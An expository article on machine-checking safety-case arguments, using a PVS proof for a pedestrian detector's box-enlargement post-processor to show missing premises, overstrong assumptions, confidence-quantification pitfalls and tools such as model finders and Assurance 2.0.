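1. For every predicted box in the training images that does not fully cover its label, they calculate how much wider and higher it would have to be.
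2. They choose a width factor and a height factor at least as large as the largest they found.
3. In operation, the post-processor multiplies the width and height of every predicted box by these factors.

The study illustrates this with three detections. One box must be made 1.9 times as wide to cover its label, another must be made 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, and the third already covers its label. The post-processor therefore makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, including boxes like the third that were already large enough.

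Each enlarged box has 2.28 times its original area, so a vehicle would sometimes brake for people who are well clear of its path. The post-processor does nothing for a pedestrian the network missed, because there is no box to enlarge. Cheng and colleagues limit their argument to pedestrians whom the detector finds but places imprecisely. They did not test the post-processor on a dataset, and the factors 1.9 and 1.2 come from the illustration.

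### Two premises and a goal

Their first argument, drawn in GSN, had one goal and two supporting claims:

- G1: in the ODD, the enlarged boxes safely cover the pedestrian.
  - E1: the training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
  - E2: in the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the ground-truth label of the pedestrian.

The argument sounds complete. The boxes are large enough in the training images, and those images are like the road, so the boxes should be large enough on the road.

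To translate the claims, Cheng and colleagues use *d* for an image and DNN(*d*) for the box that the network (a deep neural network, or DNN) predicts in it. Label(*d*) is the annotator's box and GroundTruth(*d*) is the box that the pedestrian really occupies. Enlarge is the post-processor, and Cover(*A*, *B*) means that box *A* covers box *B*. E2 then becomes:

$$\forall d:\ \mathrm{Training}(d) \rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(\mathrm{Enlarge}(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ \mathrm{Label}(d))$$

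The goal G1 has the same form, but it is about images in the ODD and about the pedestrian:

$$\forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d) \rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(\mathrm{Enlarge}(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ \mathrm{GroundTruth}(d))$$

E1 is harder to translate, because "faithful approximation" could mean many things. Cheng and colleagues chose a version that they call extremely strong, to keep the example simple. It covers every comparison *B* between two boxes, every way *F*<sub>1</sub> of processing the network's box, and every way *F*<sub>2</sub> of assigning a second box to an image. If the comparison comes out true for all training images, it comes out true for all images in the ODD:

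$$\begin{aligned}\forall B, F_1, F_2:\ & \big(\forall d:\ \mathrm{Training}(d) \rightarrow B(F_1(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ F_2(d))\big) \\ & \rightarrow \big(\forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d) \rightarrow B(F_1(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ F_2(d))\big)\end{aligned}$$

To combine E1 with E2, one can let *B* be Cover, *F*<sub>1</sub> be Enlarge and *F*<sub>2</sub> be Label. The first half of E1 is then exactly E2, so the second half must be true as well: for every image in the ODD, the enlarged box covers the label. But G1 is about the pedestrian. Someone who tried to prove G1 from these two premises would get stuck at an open goal like this one:

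```
ODD(d)
Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), Label(d))
⊢ Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), GroundTruth(d))
```

The English wording makes the difference easy to overlook. Engineers who train detectors commonly call the labels "ground truth", and E2 contains the phrase "ground-truth label of the pedestrian". A reader can then reach "the pedestrian" in G1 without noticing that the subject has changed. In the formulas, the label and the pedestrian are two different functions with nothing connecting them.

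### A pedestrian wider than the label

A countermodel with a single image shows that this is a real gap. The example uses only horizontal positions, measured in pixels. A pedestrian is walking with one leg stretched out behind them in deep shadow, and the annotator has left that leg out of the box.

| Item | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10 | 24 |
| Label | 10 | 20 |
| Network's box | 12 | 18 |
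| Enlarged box | 9.3 | 20.7 |

The network's box is 6 pixels wide and centred at 15. Multiplying its width by 1.9 gives 11.4 pixels, or 5.7 on each side of the centre, so the enlarged box runs from 9.3 to 20.7.

Suppose this image is both the entire training set and the entire ODD. E1 is true because the two sets are the same, so whatever holds for every training image also holds for every image in the ODD. E2 is true because the enlarged box extends beyond the label on both sides. But G1 is false because the last 3.3 pixels of the pedestrian lie outside the enlarged box, where the planner treats the road as free.

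This detection counts as safe under the study's criterion, which only requires the box to contain the label. The network's box has to become only about 1.67 times as wide to cover this label, but it would have to become 3 times as wide to cover the pedestrian. Engineers who learn the enlargement factor from labels that are too narrow will therefore choose one that is too small, and a test against the same labels won't reveal the error.

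### A missing safety claim and a missing piece of mathematics

Cheng and colleagues repaired the argument with two additional premises. E3 is the claim that in the training data, the label always covers the pedestrian:

$$\forall d:\ \mathrm{Training}(d) \rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(\mathrm{Label}(d),\ \mathrm{GroundTruth}(d))$$

E4 is the rule that covering is transitive, which means that a box covering another box also covers everything the other one covers:

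$$\forall A, B, C:\ (\mathrm{Cover}(A, B) \land \mathrm{Cover}(B, C)) \rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(A, C)$$

The study lists both E3 and E4 as additional arguments, but they matter to a safety case in different ways. E3 is a factual claim about the annotators' work that could be false, as it is in the countermodel, where E4 is true. The safety case therefore needs evidence for E3, perhaps from a second team redrawing a sample of the boxes under stricter instructions. A single label that cuts off a foot would refute E3 as written.

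Even people who know about the gap can easily leave it open. All three researchers later worked on a theorem about how much to enlarge a box, presented in *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022). The paper lets the label represent the object, so a claim about real pedestrians would still need E3 in addition to the theorem.

No one needs to gather evidence for E4. PVS requires it because Cheng and colleagues declared Cover as a relation between two boxes without defining it, so "covers" could mean "overlaps". Under that reading, an enlarged box from 0 to 10 overlaps a label from 8 to 20, and the label overlaps a pedestrian from 18 to 30, but the enlarged box doesn't touch the pedestrian. If this were the only image, E1, E2 and E3 would all be true, but G1 would be false.

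Defining "cover" would have made E4 unnecessary as a premise. *A* could be defined to cover *B* if *A*'s left edge is no further right than *B*'s, *A*'s right edge is no further left than *B*'s, and likewise for the top and bottom edges. Transitivity then follows from the ordinary rules for ≤, so PVS could prove it as a theorem, and E1, E2 and E3 would be enough to establish G1.

The four premises therefore call for different kinds of work:

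| Premise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| E1: training data represent the ODD | An argument about how the team collected the images, with tests on new ones |
| E2: enlarged boxes cover the labels in training | A calculation on the training set |
| E3: labels cover the pedestrians in training | An audit of the labels |
| E4: covering is transitive | A definition of "covers" and a short proof |

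### The proof in PVS

The PVS file begins by declaring two types, one for images and one for boxes, and then names the functions and relations without defining them. The post-processor, for instance, is `enlarge_by_post`, a function that turns one box into another, and the factors 1.9 and 1.2 do not appear in the file. The file lists E1 to E4 as axioms, which PVS accepts without proof, and G1 as a conjecture to prove.

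There is also an intermediate conjecture, E5, that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian in the training data. Cheng and colleagues prove E5 first because E1, which is about comparisons with the network's output, carries E5 over to the ODD directly. E1 doesn't do this for E3, because E3 doesn't mention the network. Proving E5 first means that the labels have to be right only in the training data, so nobody has to draw or check labels for what the vehicle meets on the road.

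The proof of E5 takes eight commands:

1. Three `lemma` commands add E2, E3 and E4 to the known facts.
2. A `skolem` command replaces "every image" in the goal with one image, *d1*. The proof uses no special property of *d1*, so a result about it holds for every image.
3. Two `inst` commands (short for "instantiate") apply E3 and E2 to *d1*.
4. Another `inst` command applies E4 to three boxes: the enlarged box, the label and the pedestrian in *d1*.
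5. The command `grind` starts an automatic search, which completes the proof.

Just before `grind`, the known facts and the goal look like this, with shorter names for the three boxes:

```
cover(enlarged, label) AND cover(label, pedestrian)
    => cover(enlarged, pedestrian)
in_training_set(d1) => cover(label, pedestrian)
in_training_set(d1) => cover(enlarged, label)
⊢ in_training_set(d1) => cover(enlarged, pedestrian)
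```

If *d1* is in the training set, the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian. These are the two conditions of the first fact, so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian.

The user proves G1 with three more commands, which add E1 and E5 to the known facts and run `grind` again. This time, the comparison *B* in E1 has to be Cover, *F*<sub>1</sub> the post-processor and *F*<sub>2</sub> the ground truth. The first half of E1 then matches E5, and the second half is G1.

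The proof has only eleven commands, and an attentive reviewer could have found the missing claim about labels without PVS. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare their method with a review. They print the completed proof rather than a failed attempt, so it is unclear whether they found the gap by running PVS or while writing the formulas, which is how Rushby noticed the unused integrity levels. Either way, writing the formula for G1 requires deciding whether the second box is the label or the pedestrian.

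Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that translating and documenting an argument takes extra work. They expect the work to be worthwhile for teams that release new versions often, since these teams can keep the argument and update only the parts that change. They give no figures for how much work the method adds or saves.

### Full confidence in the premises

The missing claim about labels also led Cheng and colleagues to criticise methods that attach numbers to safety arguments. In these methods, assessors rate how much they believe each piece of evidence, and formulas combine the ratings into a degree of belief in the top claim. According to Nešić (2021), people can consider a claim true if the calculated belief is higher than a threshold they set in advance.

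Many of the methods use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an observer who assigns a belief of 0.2 to an indicator light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leaves the remaining 0.3 undecided. With ordinary probability, the observer would have to divide the 0.3 between "on" and "off".

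Suppose assessors are 100% confident in both E1 and E2. Cheng and colleagues warn that someone who applies Dempster's rule, a formula for combining evidence, to the argument's structure may then conclude that they can be 100% confident in G1. But in the countermodel, both premises are true and G1 is false.

Some methods do have this weakness. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA. One of them, by Ayoub and colleagues, takes a weighted average when several premises each support part of a claim, and does not separately rate the step from the premises to the claim. With full belief in E1 and E2, the average is 1 whatever the weights.

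Graydon and Holloway found that averages can also hide a bad proof. They used this method to rate an argument about 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.801. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so that the proof for one hazard did not show what it was meant to. That proof's rating dropped from 0.8 to 0.05, but the top claim's rating dropped only to 0.765.

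Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combined number can count only as an upper bound. That is reasonable if the number measures how much this particular argument supports G1, because doubt about the labels can only reduce that support. But it isn't an upper bound on the probability that G1 is true, because G1 can be true even when the argument for it is bad. If the pedestrian in the countermodel had ended at 20.5 instead of 24, the label would still have been too narrow, but the enlarged box would have covered the pedestrian.

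### Rating the inference step as well

Other belief-function methods also ask how well the premises support the conclusion. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, attach a statement called a warrant to each step, which explains why the premises justify the claim. Assessors rate the warrant as well as the premises, on a scale with verbal levels such as "with very low confidence tolerable". For arguments whose conclusion is true exactly when all the premises are, Graydon and Holloway report this formula, where *c* is the conclusion, *w* the warrant and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> the premises:

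$$\mathrm{Bel}(c) = \mathrm{Bel}(w) \times \mathrm{Bel}(a_1) \times \dots \times \mathrm{Bel}(a_n)$$

The detector argument fits this type only roughly, since G1 could be true even if E1 or E2 were false. The formula still shows how belief in G1 depends on the warrant. If an assessor fully believes both premises but has a belief of 0.7 in the warrant, their belief in G1 is 0.7. That belief reaches 1 only if the assessor is also certain that E1 and E2 are enough to establish G1.

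Cheng and colleagues cite Cyra and Górski's method among those they criticise, but their objection, as worded, doesn't apply to it, because in that method full confidence in the premises does not automatically become full confidence in the conclusion. The assessor also has to consider whether the premises are sufficient, which is useful because they might think of the labels while doing so.

An assessor who doesn't think of them will rate the warrant as certain, and the formula will again give 100%. So an assessor can use the method to record the doubt but not to find it. An assessor who settles on 0.7 because something about the step seems weak also hasn't told the engineers what to fix. With E3 written down, they know they have to check the labels.

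Guiochet and colleagues also rate their confidence in the inference. For a claim with one premise, confidence in the claim is confidence in the premise multiplied by *p*, the confidence in the inference. Even with full confidence in the premise, confidence in the claim is only *p*. When a claim needs two premises together, each premise has a weight, *p* or *q*, and full confidence in both makes confidence in the claim the average of the two weights.

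This second formula suits the detector argument badly. If both weights are 0.8, full confidence in E1 and E2 gives 0.8 for G1. If confidence in E2 then falls almost to zero, the result is still about 0.16. Guiochet and colleagues expect such a remainder because they take weights below 1 to mean that the premises aren't all strictly necessary. But E1 alone gives no reason to believe that the boxes cover anyone. Using the weights to express doubt about the step also makes the argument more tolerant of a missing premise.

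More recent methods state the relation between premises and conclusion more precisely. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write it as logical expressions and attach uncertainty to each. Burton, one of the three researchers behind the detector study, has also worked on the problem. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use subjective logic, a calculus of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Their rule extends a standard formula of probability, in which *x* stands for the assumptions and *y* for the guarantee:

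$$P(y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) + P(\bar{x})\,P(y \mid \bar{x})$$

If *x* means that E1 and E2 are both true and *y* is G1, full confidence in the premises makes *P*(*x*) equal to 1 and removes the second term, leaving only the probability of G1 given E1 and E2. Assessors have to estimate this probability separately, and their estimate should reflect any doubts about the labels. In one example, the claim is that a traffic-sign recognition network correctly classifies every image of a construction sign, and the evidence is a recall of 98%. That result refutes the claim as worded, so the 98% makes sense only as the chance of recognising the next sign.

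The newest of these schemes comes partly from the same Fraunhofer institute. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give every inference step in a GSN diagram an explicit warrant with its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Engineers can support the warrant with a further argument, which could include E3 if someone thought of it.

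All these methods need numbers for the strength of an inference, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Cyra and Górski tested their method on 31 master's students, who rated warrants and conclusions in simple arguments. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 levels on the scale, depending on the type of argument and what they were rating. The experiment measured how consistent the students were and how closely their ratings agreed with the formulas. It did not test whether they noticed missing premises.

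A logical check does not supply such numbers either, but it makes them easier to interpret. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) base a new method for calculating confidence on how claims break down into sub-claims. The breakdown matters because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false, even if doubts about the premises are related.

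Suppose the engineers put the chance that E1 is false at 1%, which would be hard to defend for such a strong premise. They put the chance at 2% for E2 and 5% for E3, and they have proved E4. These doubts add up to 8%, so G1 is true with a probability of at least 92%. Leaving out E3 would have raised the result to 97%, but the rule would not have applied, because E1 and E2 do not imply G1.

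## What faults can remain in an argument that passes?

PVS accepts the completed pedestrian argument because G1, the claim that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian throughout the ODD, follows from E1 to E4. PVS checks nothing else, so an argument that passes can still have an absurd premise or a formula that leaves out part of what its English version means, and the pedestrian argument has both faults.

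### E1 leaves no room for new images

E1, the premise that the training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD, covers every comparison *B*, every way *F*<sub>1</sub> of processing the network's box and every way *F*<sub>2</sub> of assigning a second box to an image. The proof uses only Cover, Enlarge and GroundTruth, but E1 also applies to combinations that nobody had in mind, such as this one:

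1. Pick two different boxes, *a* and *b*.
2. Let *F*<sub>2</sub> assign *a* to every image in the training set and *b* to every other image.
3. Let *B* mean "the second box is *a*". This comparison ignores the network's box, so *F*<sub>1</sub> can be anything.

For every training image, the second box is *a*, so the first half of E1 is true. E1 then guarantees the second half, which is that the second box is *a* for every image in the ODD. But *F*<sub>2</sub> assigns *a* only to training images. Every image in the ODD must therefore be a training image:

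$$\forall d:\ \mathrm{ODD}(d) \rightarrow \mathrm{Training}(d)$$

The converse is also true. If the training set contains every image in the ODD, then whatever holds for all training images holds throughout the ODD, and E1 is true. So E1 is true exactly when the team has already collected every image the vehicle's camera will ever record in its ODD. The campus shuttle would record a new image on its first morning, because an image consists of millions of numbers and changing any one of them makes a new image.

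The problem comes from *F*<sub>2</sub>, which covers every way of assigning a box to an image, including ways that depend on looking up whether the image is in the training set. PVS doesn't flag the consequence, and Cheng and colleagues don't mention it, though they acknowledge that their condition is "extremely strong". They describe E1 as requiring the network to behave in the ODD as it did in training, which sounds demanding but not impossible.

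The derivation uses one fact that is missing from the PVS file, namely that at least two different boxes exist. Nobody would dispute this fact, but a program that searches the file for faults won't have access to it.

### Weakening E1

The engineers could repair E1 by making it cover fewer combinations, for example by fixing *F*<sub>2</sub> as the ground truth and leaving *B* and *F*<sub>1</sub> free. E1 would then allow new images, but it would still be far too strong. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> leave the network's box unchanged, and let *B*(*x*, *y*) mean "in some training image, the network drew *x* and the pedestrian occupied *y*". This is true for all training images, so E1 makes it true throughout the ODD. Every pair of predicted box and real pedestrian position that the shuttle meets must then match a pair from training to the pixel.

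| What E1 covers | What it then means |
|---|---|
| Every *B*, *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> | Every ODD image is a training image |
| Every *B* and *F*<sub>1</sub>, with the ground truth as *F*<sub>2</sub> | Every pair of predicted box and pedestrian in the ODD also occurs in training |
| Only Cover, Enlarge and the ground truth | If the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in training, they cover every pedestrian in the ODD |

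Engineers could hope to support only the narrowest version, which says that E5, the intermediate result about the training data, implies G1. The proof still works, because G1 follows from E5 and this implication. But the argument now assumes that success in training carries over to the road, which is exactly what a sceptical assessor would question.

Philosophers call this begging the question, and Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, worked out tests for it that a theorem prover can carry out. The subject was Anselm's eleventh-century argument that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist. In the strictest test, a premise *Q* begs the question if it is equivalent to the conclusion *C* once the other premises *P* are in place:

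$$P \vdash (C \equiv Q)$$

The narrow version of E1 fails this test. E2, E3 and E4 prove E5, and once E5 is known, "E5 implies G1" is true exactly when G1 is. The original E1 passes, because G1 does not imply that the training set contains every image in the ODD. But it passes only because it claims much more than the argument needs, and Rushby points out that a premise can pass the test this way.

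Rushby does not treat begging the question as a logical error and leaves readers to decide how much it matters. It makes the conclusion of a philosophical proof unsurprising, but a safety case does not need a surprising conclusion, and it helps an assessor to see that the whole inference from the data to the road depends on one sentence. However, when the argument begs the question, its machine-checked part establishes only E5, a fact about images that the team already has.

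The narrow version is also an odd way to express generalisation. In classical logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If a single enlarged box in the training set fails to cover its pedestrian, this version of E1 is true whatever happens on the road. It also implies nothing about a detector that succeeds on 97% of the training images. The engineers would need a statistical premise for that case.

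One of the next steps Cheng and colleagues list is an automatic search for the weakest condition that lets the proof succeed. Without further restrictions, the search would return the statement that the other premises imply the conclusion, because that is the weakest premise that completes any argument. To get a more useful premise, the engineers would have to limit the search to premises they can test.

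### A detector that always draws one box

Another fault is in the types. In the PVS file, the network, the annotator and the ground truth are each a function from an image to a box. Such a function gives exactly one box for every image, so every image must contain one pedestrian, and the network must always draw one box for that person. The file cannot represent an empty road, two pedestrians side by side, or a pedestrian whom the network misses.

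G1 omits the study's restriction to pedestrians whom the detector finds, and G1's English version, that the enlarged boxes "can safely cover the pedestrian", sounds like a claim about all pedestrians. A reviewer looking for a false premise won't find the problem, because it isn't in a premise.

Engineers could repair this with a new predicate, Detected(*d*), which is true if the network drew a box for the pedestrian in image *d*. They worked out the enlargement factors only from boxes that the network drew, so they are entitled only to a narrower E2:

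$$\begin{aligned}\forall d:\ & (\mathrm{Training}(d) \land \mathrm{Detected}(d)) \\ & \rightarrow \mathrm{Cover}(\mathrm{Enlarge}(\mathrm{DNN}(d)),\ \mathrm{Label}(d))\end{aligned}$$

The proof of E5 now fails because no premise implies that the network detected the pedestrian in *d1*. The missing sub-claim, that the network detects every pedestrian, is probably the hardest in the case to support. PVS could have exposed this omission, but only if the types had allowed the network to miss a pedestrian.

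The study's prose describes Cover as a relation between sets of boxes, but a comment in the PVS file describes the type as a single bounding box. PVS proves G1 with the same eleven commands under both readings, since the file never defines what a box is. If each image has one box, the engineers can make E2 true by choosing large enough enlargement factors. With sets, the network could return an empty set, and one missed person in the training data would make E2 false, however large the factors.

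### One word with two meanings

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives a tiny example of how such a double meaning passes a formal check. It concerns a fictional company, Desert Bank, and the premises are written in the logic programming language Prolog. In English, they are:

- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is adjacent to a river.
- If *X* is a *Z*, and a *Z* is adjacent to *Y*, then *X* is adjacent to *Y*.

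An argument that passes a machine check can still contain equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. For example, Prolog can derive that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river from one premise where "bank" means a business and another where it means the edge of a river. A human reader notices the two meanings at once, but software that works only on the form of an argument can't detect them, because the word is the same in both premises.

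In a real safety case, the two meanings would be closer together. Suppose the annotators' instructions define a pedestrian as a person on foot. An auditor checks the labels against the people on foot in the training images, finds no mistakes and accepts E3. The shuttle's operator reads "pedestrian" in G1 as anyone on the crossing, including a student in a wheelchair. E3 and G1 both use the symbol GroundTruth, so the proof passes. Formalisation exposed the gap between the label and the pedestrian because Cheng and colleagues gave them separate symbols, but it can't expose a difference between two meanings that share a symbol.

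The word "cover" can be misused in the same way. E4 is the only premise about Cover in general, and it requires only that Cover be transitive. "Is at least as tall as" is also transitive. On that reading, E2 and E3 could both be true, but G1 would mean only that the enlarged box is at least as tall as the pedestrian, and the box could still be on the wrong side of the road.

Rushby found a similar weakness in versions of Anselm's argument. After a slight rearrangement, PVS could prove the conclusion without using the definition of God, so the same proof would work for anything else. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo had made the point by using the argument to "prove" that a most perfect island exists. This generality does no harm in a safety argument as long as everyone who supplies evidence gives the symbols the same meaning. Defining Cover by the edges of the boxes would rule out the reading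 about height, but GroundTruth has no such definition.

### Rules that someone simply asserts

An author who can't prove a step can always add it as a premise. Graydon gives this example:

$$\mathrm{code\_reviewed} \land \mathrm{unit\_tests\_passed} \Rightarrow \mathrm{meets\_deadlines}$$

Code review and unit tests do not show that a program will finish on time when it shares a processor with other programs. But if someone adds an axiom that they do, a theorem prover will use it to derive the claim about deadlines, and each step of the proof will be correct. Cheng and colleagues could have hidden their own discovery in this way. If they had made "E1 and E2 imply G1" an axiom, PVS would have proved G1 at once, and nobody would have had to think about the labels.

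Adding an asserted rule can make any argument valid, so validity alone is weak evidence of quality. Bloomfield and Rushby's "something missing here" placeholder has the same logical effect, but its wording makes the lack of support obvious, while a rule with a sensible name looks like engineering knowledge.

A modest precaution is to label rules and facts differently. In the 2013 hazard example, Rushby marked premises that rest on evidence with the keyword POSTULATE and rules of reasoning with AXIOM. PVS treats the two keywords as synonyms, so the distinction helps only human readers, who can easily find the rules and ask who justified them. The detector file marks all four premises as axioms, although E2 and E3 are facts about a dataset.

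E1 is itself an asserted rule. Graydon warns that an author may assert an inductive generalisation, from some members of a set to all of them, as a deductive rule. The prover can't check whether the set in the formula is missing members that exist in the real world.

Graydon also disagrees with Rushby's 2010 suggestion that machine checking could let experts concentrate on the parts of a case that logic can't handle. Graydon argues that reviewers who see only those parts can't judge them, because whether a premise is acceptable depends on how the argument uses it. For example, engineers may measure a program's running time as if nothing ever interrupted it. That assumption is false, but the figure may still be usable if another part of the argument adds the time that interruptions take. Rushby's switches help somewhat to show where a premise matters, but reviewers still need to read the argument.

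### Testing whether the premises can all be true

Contradictory premises imply everything, so a proof from them is worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an automatic test for such premises, used while AI agents translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. After an agent finishes a proof, a program replaces the goal with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. A proof that depends on the goal will now fail. If the proof still succeeds, the premises most likely contradict each other.

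The test caught an error in a theorem about the zeros of a function, the points where its value is zero. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because the function has zeros with ever smaller positive real parts, so none could come first. Lean accepted the proof, and every language model that compared the Lean statement with the source accepted the statement.

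The test needs a finished proof, and it finds only contradictions that the proof uses. In the shuttle case with two conflicting stopping distances, a proof that uses only the 20-metre premise would pass. False alarms are also common. Mei and Douglas ran this test and some simpler checks for empty statements on six research-level mathematics projects, and 8 of the 12 alarms were false.

A more thorough approach is to show that the premises can all be true together. PVS supports this through theory interpretations, in which the user gives each undefined symbol a concrete meaning and then proves that the axioms hold. Rushby did this for a version of Anselm's argument by interpreting beings as the natural numbers, with all of them existing and none greater than any other. The premises were true under this interpretation, so they were consistent. But this also meant that they allowed a world in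 which nothing is greater than anything else, which Anselm did not intend.

The detector premises would also pass a consistency check. E1 to E4 are all true for a single image that belongs to both the training set and the ODD, if the network's box, the enlarged box, the label and the pedestrian all coincide. Consistency is a weak requirement, since a premise can meet it and still be false on every real road.

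### Searching for an image outside the training set

E1 becomes contradictory only when someone adds an obvious fact, for example that the shuttle will record new images. Reviewers can therefore write down an unwanted consequence, such as "every ODD image is a training image", and check whether it can be false when the premises are true.

Model finders automate this search. Nitpick, which works with Isabelle, looks for a finite model that satisfies the axioms but falsifies a given statement, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019). It translates the problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values satisfying a large formula. If the engineers gave Nitpick E1 to E4 and the unwanted statement, they would hope for a model with an ODD image outside the training set.

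Finding a model could mislead an engineer. A model with one box and two images, only one of them in the training set, satisfies all four premises. The derivation about E1 fails in this model because it needs two boxes, *a* and *b*, to tell training images from others. An engineer who noted only that a model exists would wrongly conclude that E1 is not at fault. One who looked at the model would see that it has a single box and add the premise that at least two exist.

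After that, no model of any size remains. With two boxes and two images, E1 covers 16 comparisons, 4 choices of *F*<sub>1</sub> and 4 choices of *F*<sub>2</sub>, so a computer would have only 256 combinations to try. But failing to find a small model doesn't rule out a larger one. The engineers would still have to prove the unwanted statement, and to do so they would have to invent the peculiar *F*<sub>2</sub>, whereas every function PVS needed to prove G1 was already in the file.

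Similar tools now check large collections of formal mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 statements in total. Their checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of the defect. One faulty problem assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a certain pattern. Lean's library counts 0 as a period, so no positive *N* could satisfy the assumption, and any conclusion followed from it.

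Faults that produce a counterexample or a contradiction are easier to find than a mismatch between a formal statement and its source. In an audit of 367 formal statements from one of these collections, *Ground False* found that 104 were mathematically false and another 100 were not false but still didn't match their source. A search for counterexamples can't expose a true statement that formalizes the wrong claim. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how an AI system solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. These error rates come from mathematics and can't be carried over to safety cases, but the mathematical source texts were mostly far more precise than "a faithful approximation of the ODD".

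Faults in the prover itself are a smaller worry, but they do occur. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved.

### Removing premises

Reviewers can also delete premises, as with Rushby's switches, to find any that the proof doesn't need. In the detector argument, G1 no longer follows if any one of E1 to E4 is missing, so deletion doesn't reveal that E1 is too strong.

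Replacing a premise with a weaker one reveals more, but someone has to think of the weaker version first. For example, the proof of G1 still succeeds when E1 covers only Cover, Enlarge and the ground truth, so the original E1 is much stronger than the proof requires.

Graydon makes a different objection to deletion, that errors in evidence are often a matter of degree. Deleting E2 shows what would happen if there were no assurance that the boxes cover the labels. It doesn't show what would happen if a few boxes fell short by 3 pixels, which could be harmless if the planner keeps a margin around each box and dangerous otherwise. No deletion can bring the missed pedestrian back into the argument, because the types exclude that case before the first premise.

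## Can a tool find missing claims by comparing a case with written rules?

Deleting or weakening premises can't reveal a topic that an argument never mentions. To report such a gap, a program needs to compare the argument with something else, such as a list of what every case for a pedestrian detector should contain. Engineers can write this list as logical rules, and the Clarissa toolset checks safety cases against such rules. Clarissa supports Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases. The method itself can expose some missing claims before any program runs.

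### Building a case in small steps

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the goal of Assurance 2.0 indefeasible confidence. Developers must examine all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none is left that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the developers have identified them and judged the risk to be small. This standard is demanding even for flight controls and nuclear plants, the systems the paper mainly addresses, which engineers can almost completely understand. It is harder to meet for a trained network, which nobody understands that well.

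Every step in the argument must be one of five kinds, shown here with examples from the campus shuttle:

| Step | What it does | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe at the crossing" becomes "stops before it reaches any pedestrian" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | A claim about pedestrians becomes a claim about labels |
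| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | All lighting becomes day, dusk and night |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | Stopping distance follows from speed and braking force |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A track report supports the stopping distance |

A step can also have a side claim, which explains why the lower claims are enough. Logically it is another sub-claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate so that people pay attention to it. For a list of hazards, the side claim has to establish that the list is complete and that the argument considers the hazards in combination.

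Evidence in the argument usually supports a claim about something measured, which then supports a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. These figures supported a measured claim about damage, but deciding where to put armour required a useful claim about survival. Every plane in the sample had survived, so the figures showed where a plane could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

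The detector argument has a similar gap. The engineers found by measurement that the enlarged boxes cover the labels in the training images, but the useful claim is that the boxes cover the pedestrians. An engineer who wrote down both claims would have to justify the step between them with E3, the premise that the labels cover the pedestrians. So the method could have led someone to the missing claim without formulas, but only if they noticed that a label and a pedestrian are different things.

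### What the structural check accepts

Clarissa extends ASCE, an editor from the British firm Adelard in which engineers draw Assurance 2.0 cases. To check validity, ASCE treats each claim as a single unit and ignores its meaning. Leaving doubts aside, a case is valid if it forms one connected diagram with a single top claim, and every branch ends in evidence or an assumption. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *CLARISSA* that ASCE also reports structural omissions, including missing side claims.

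This is a much weaker test than a proof in PVS. In Assurance 2.0, each reasoning step is a premise that people should believe because of the written justification beside it. The original detector argument, with only E1 and E2 below G1, would pass once both had evidence and the step had a side claim, whatever that side claim said. Bloomfield and Rushby openly leave it to people to judge whether the sub-claims are enough.

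A reviewer who doubts a step attaches a defeater to it. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, express the effect as a rule in a logic program:

```
parent_claim :- sub_claims, side_claims, -defeater.
```

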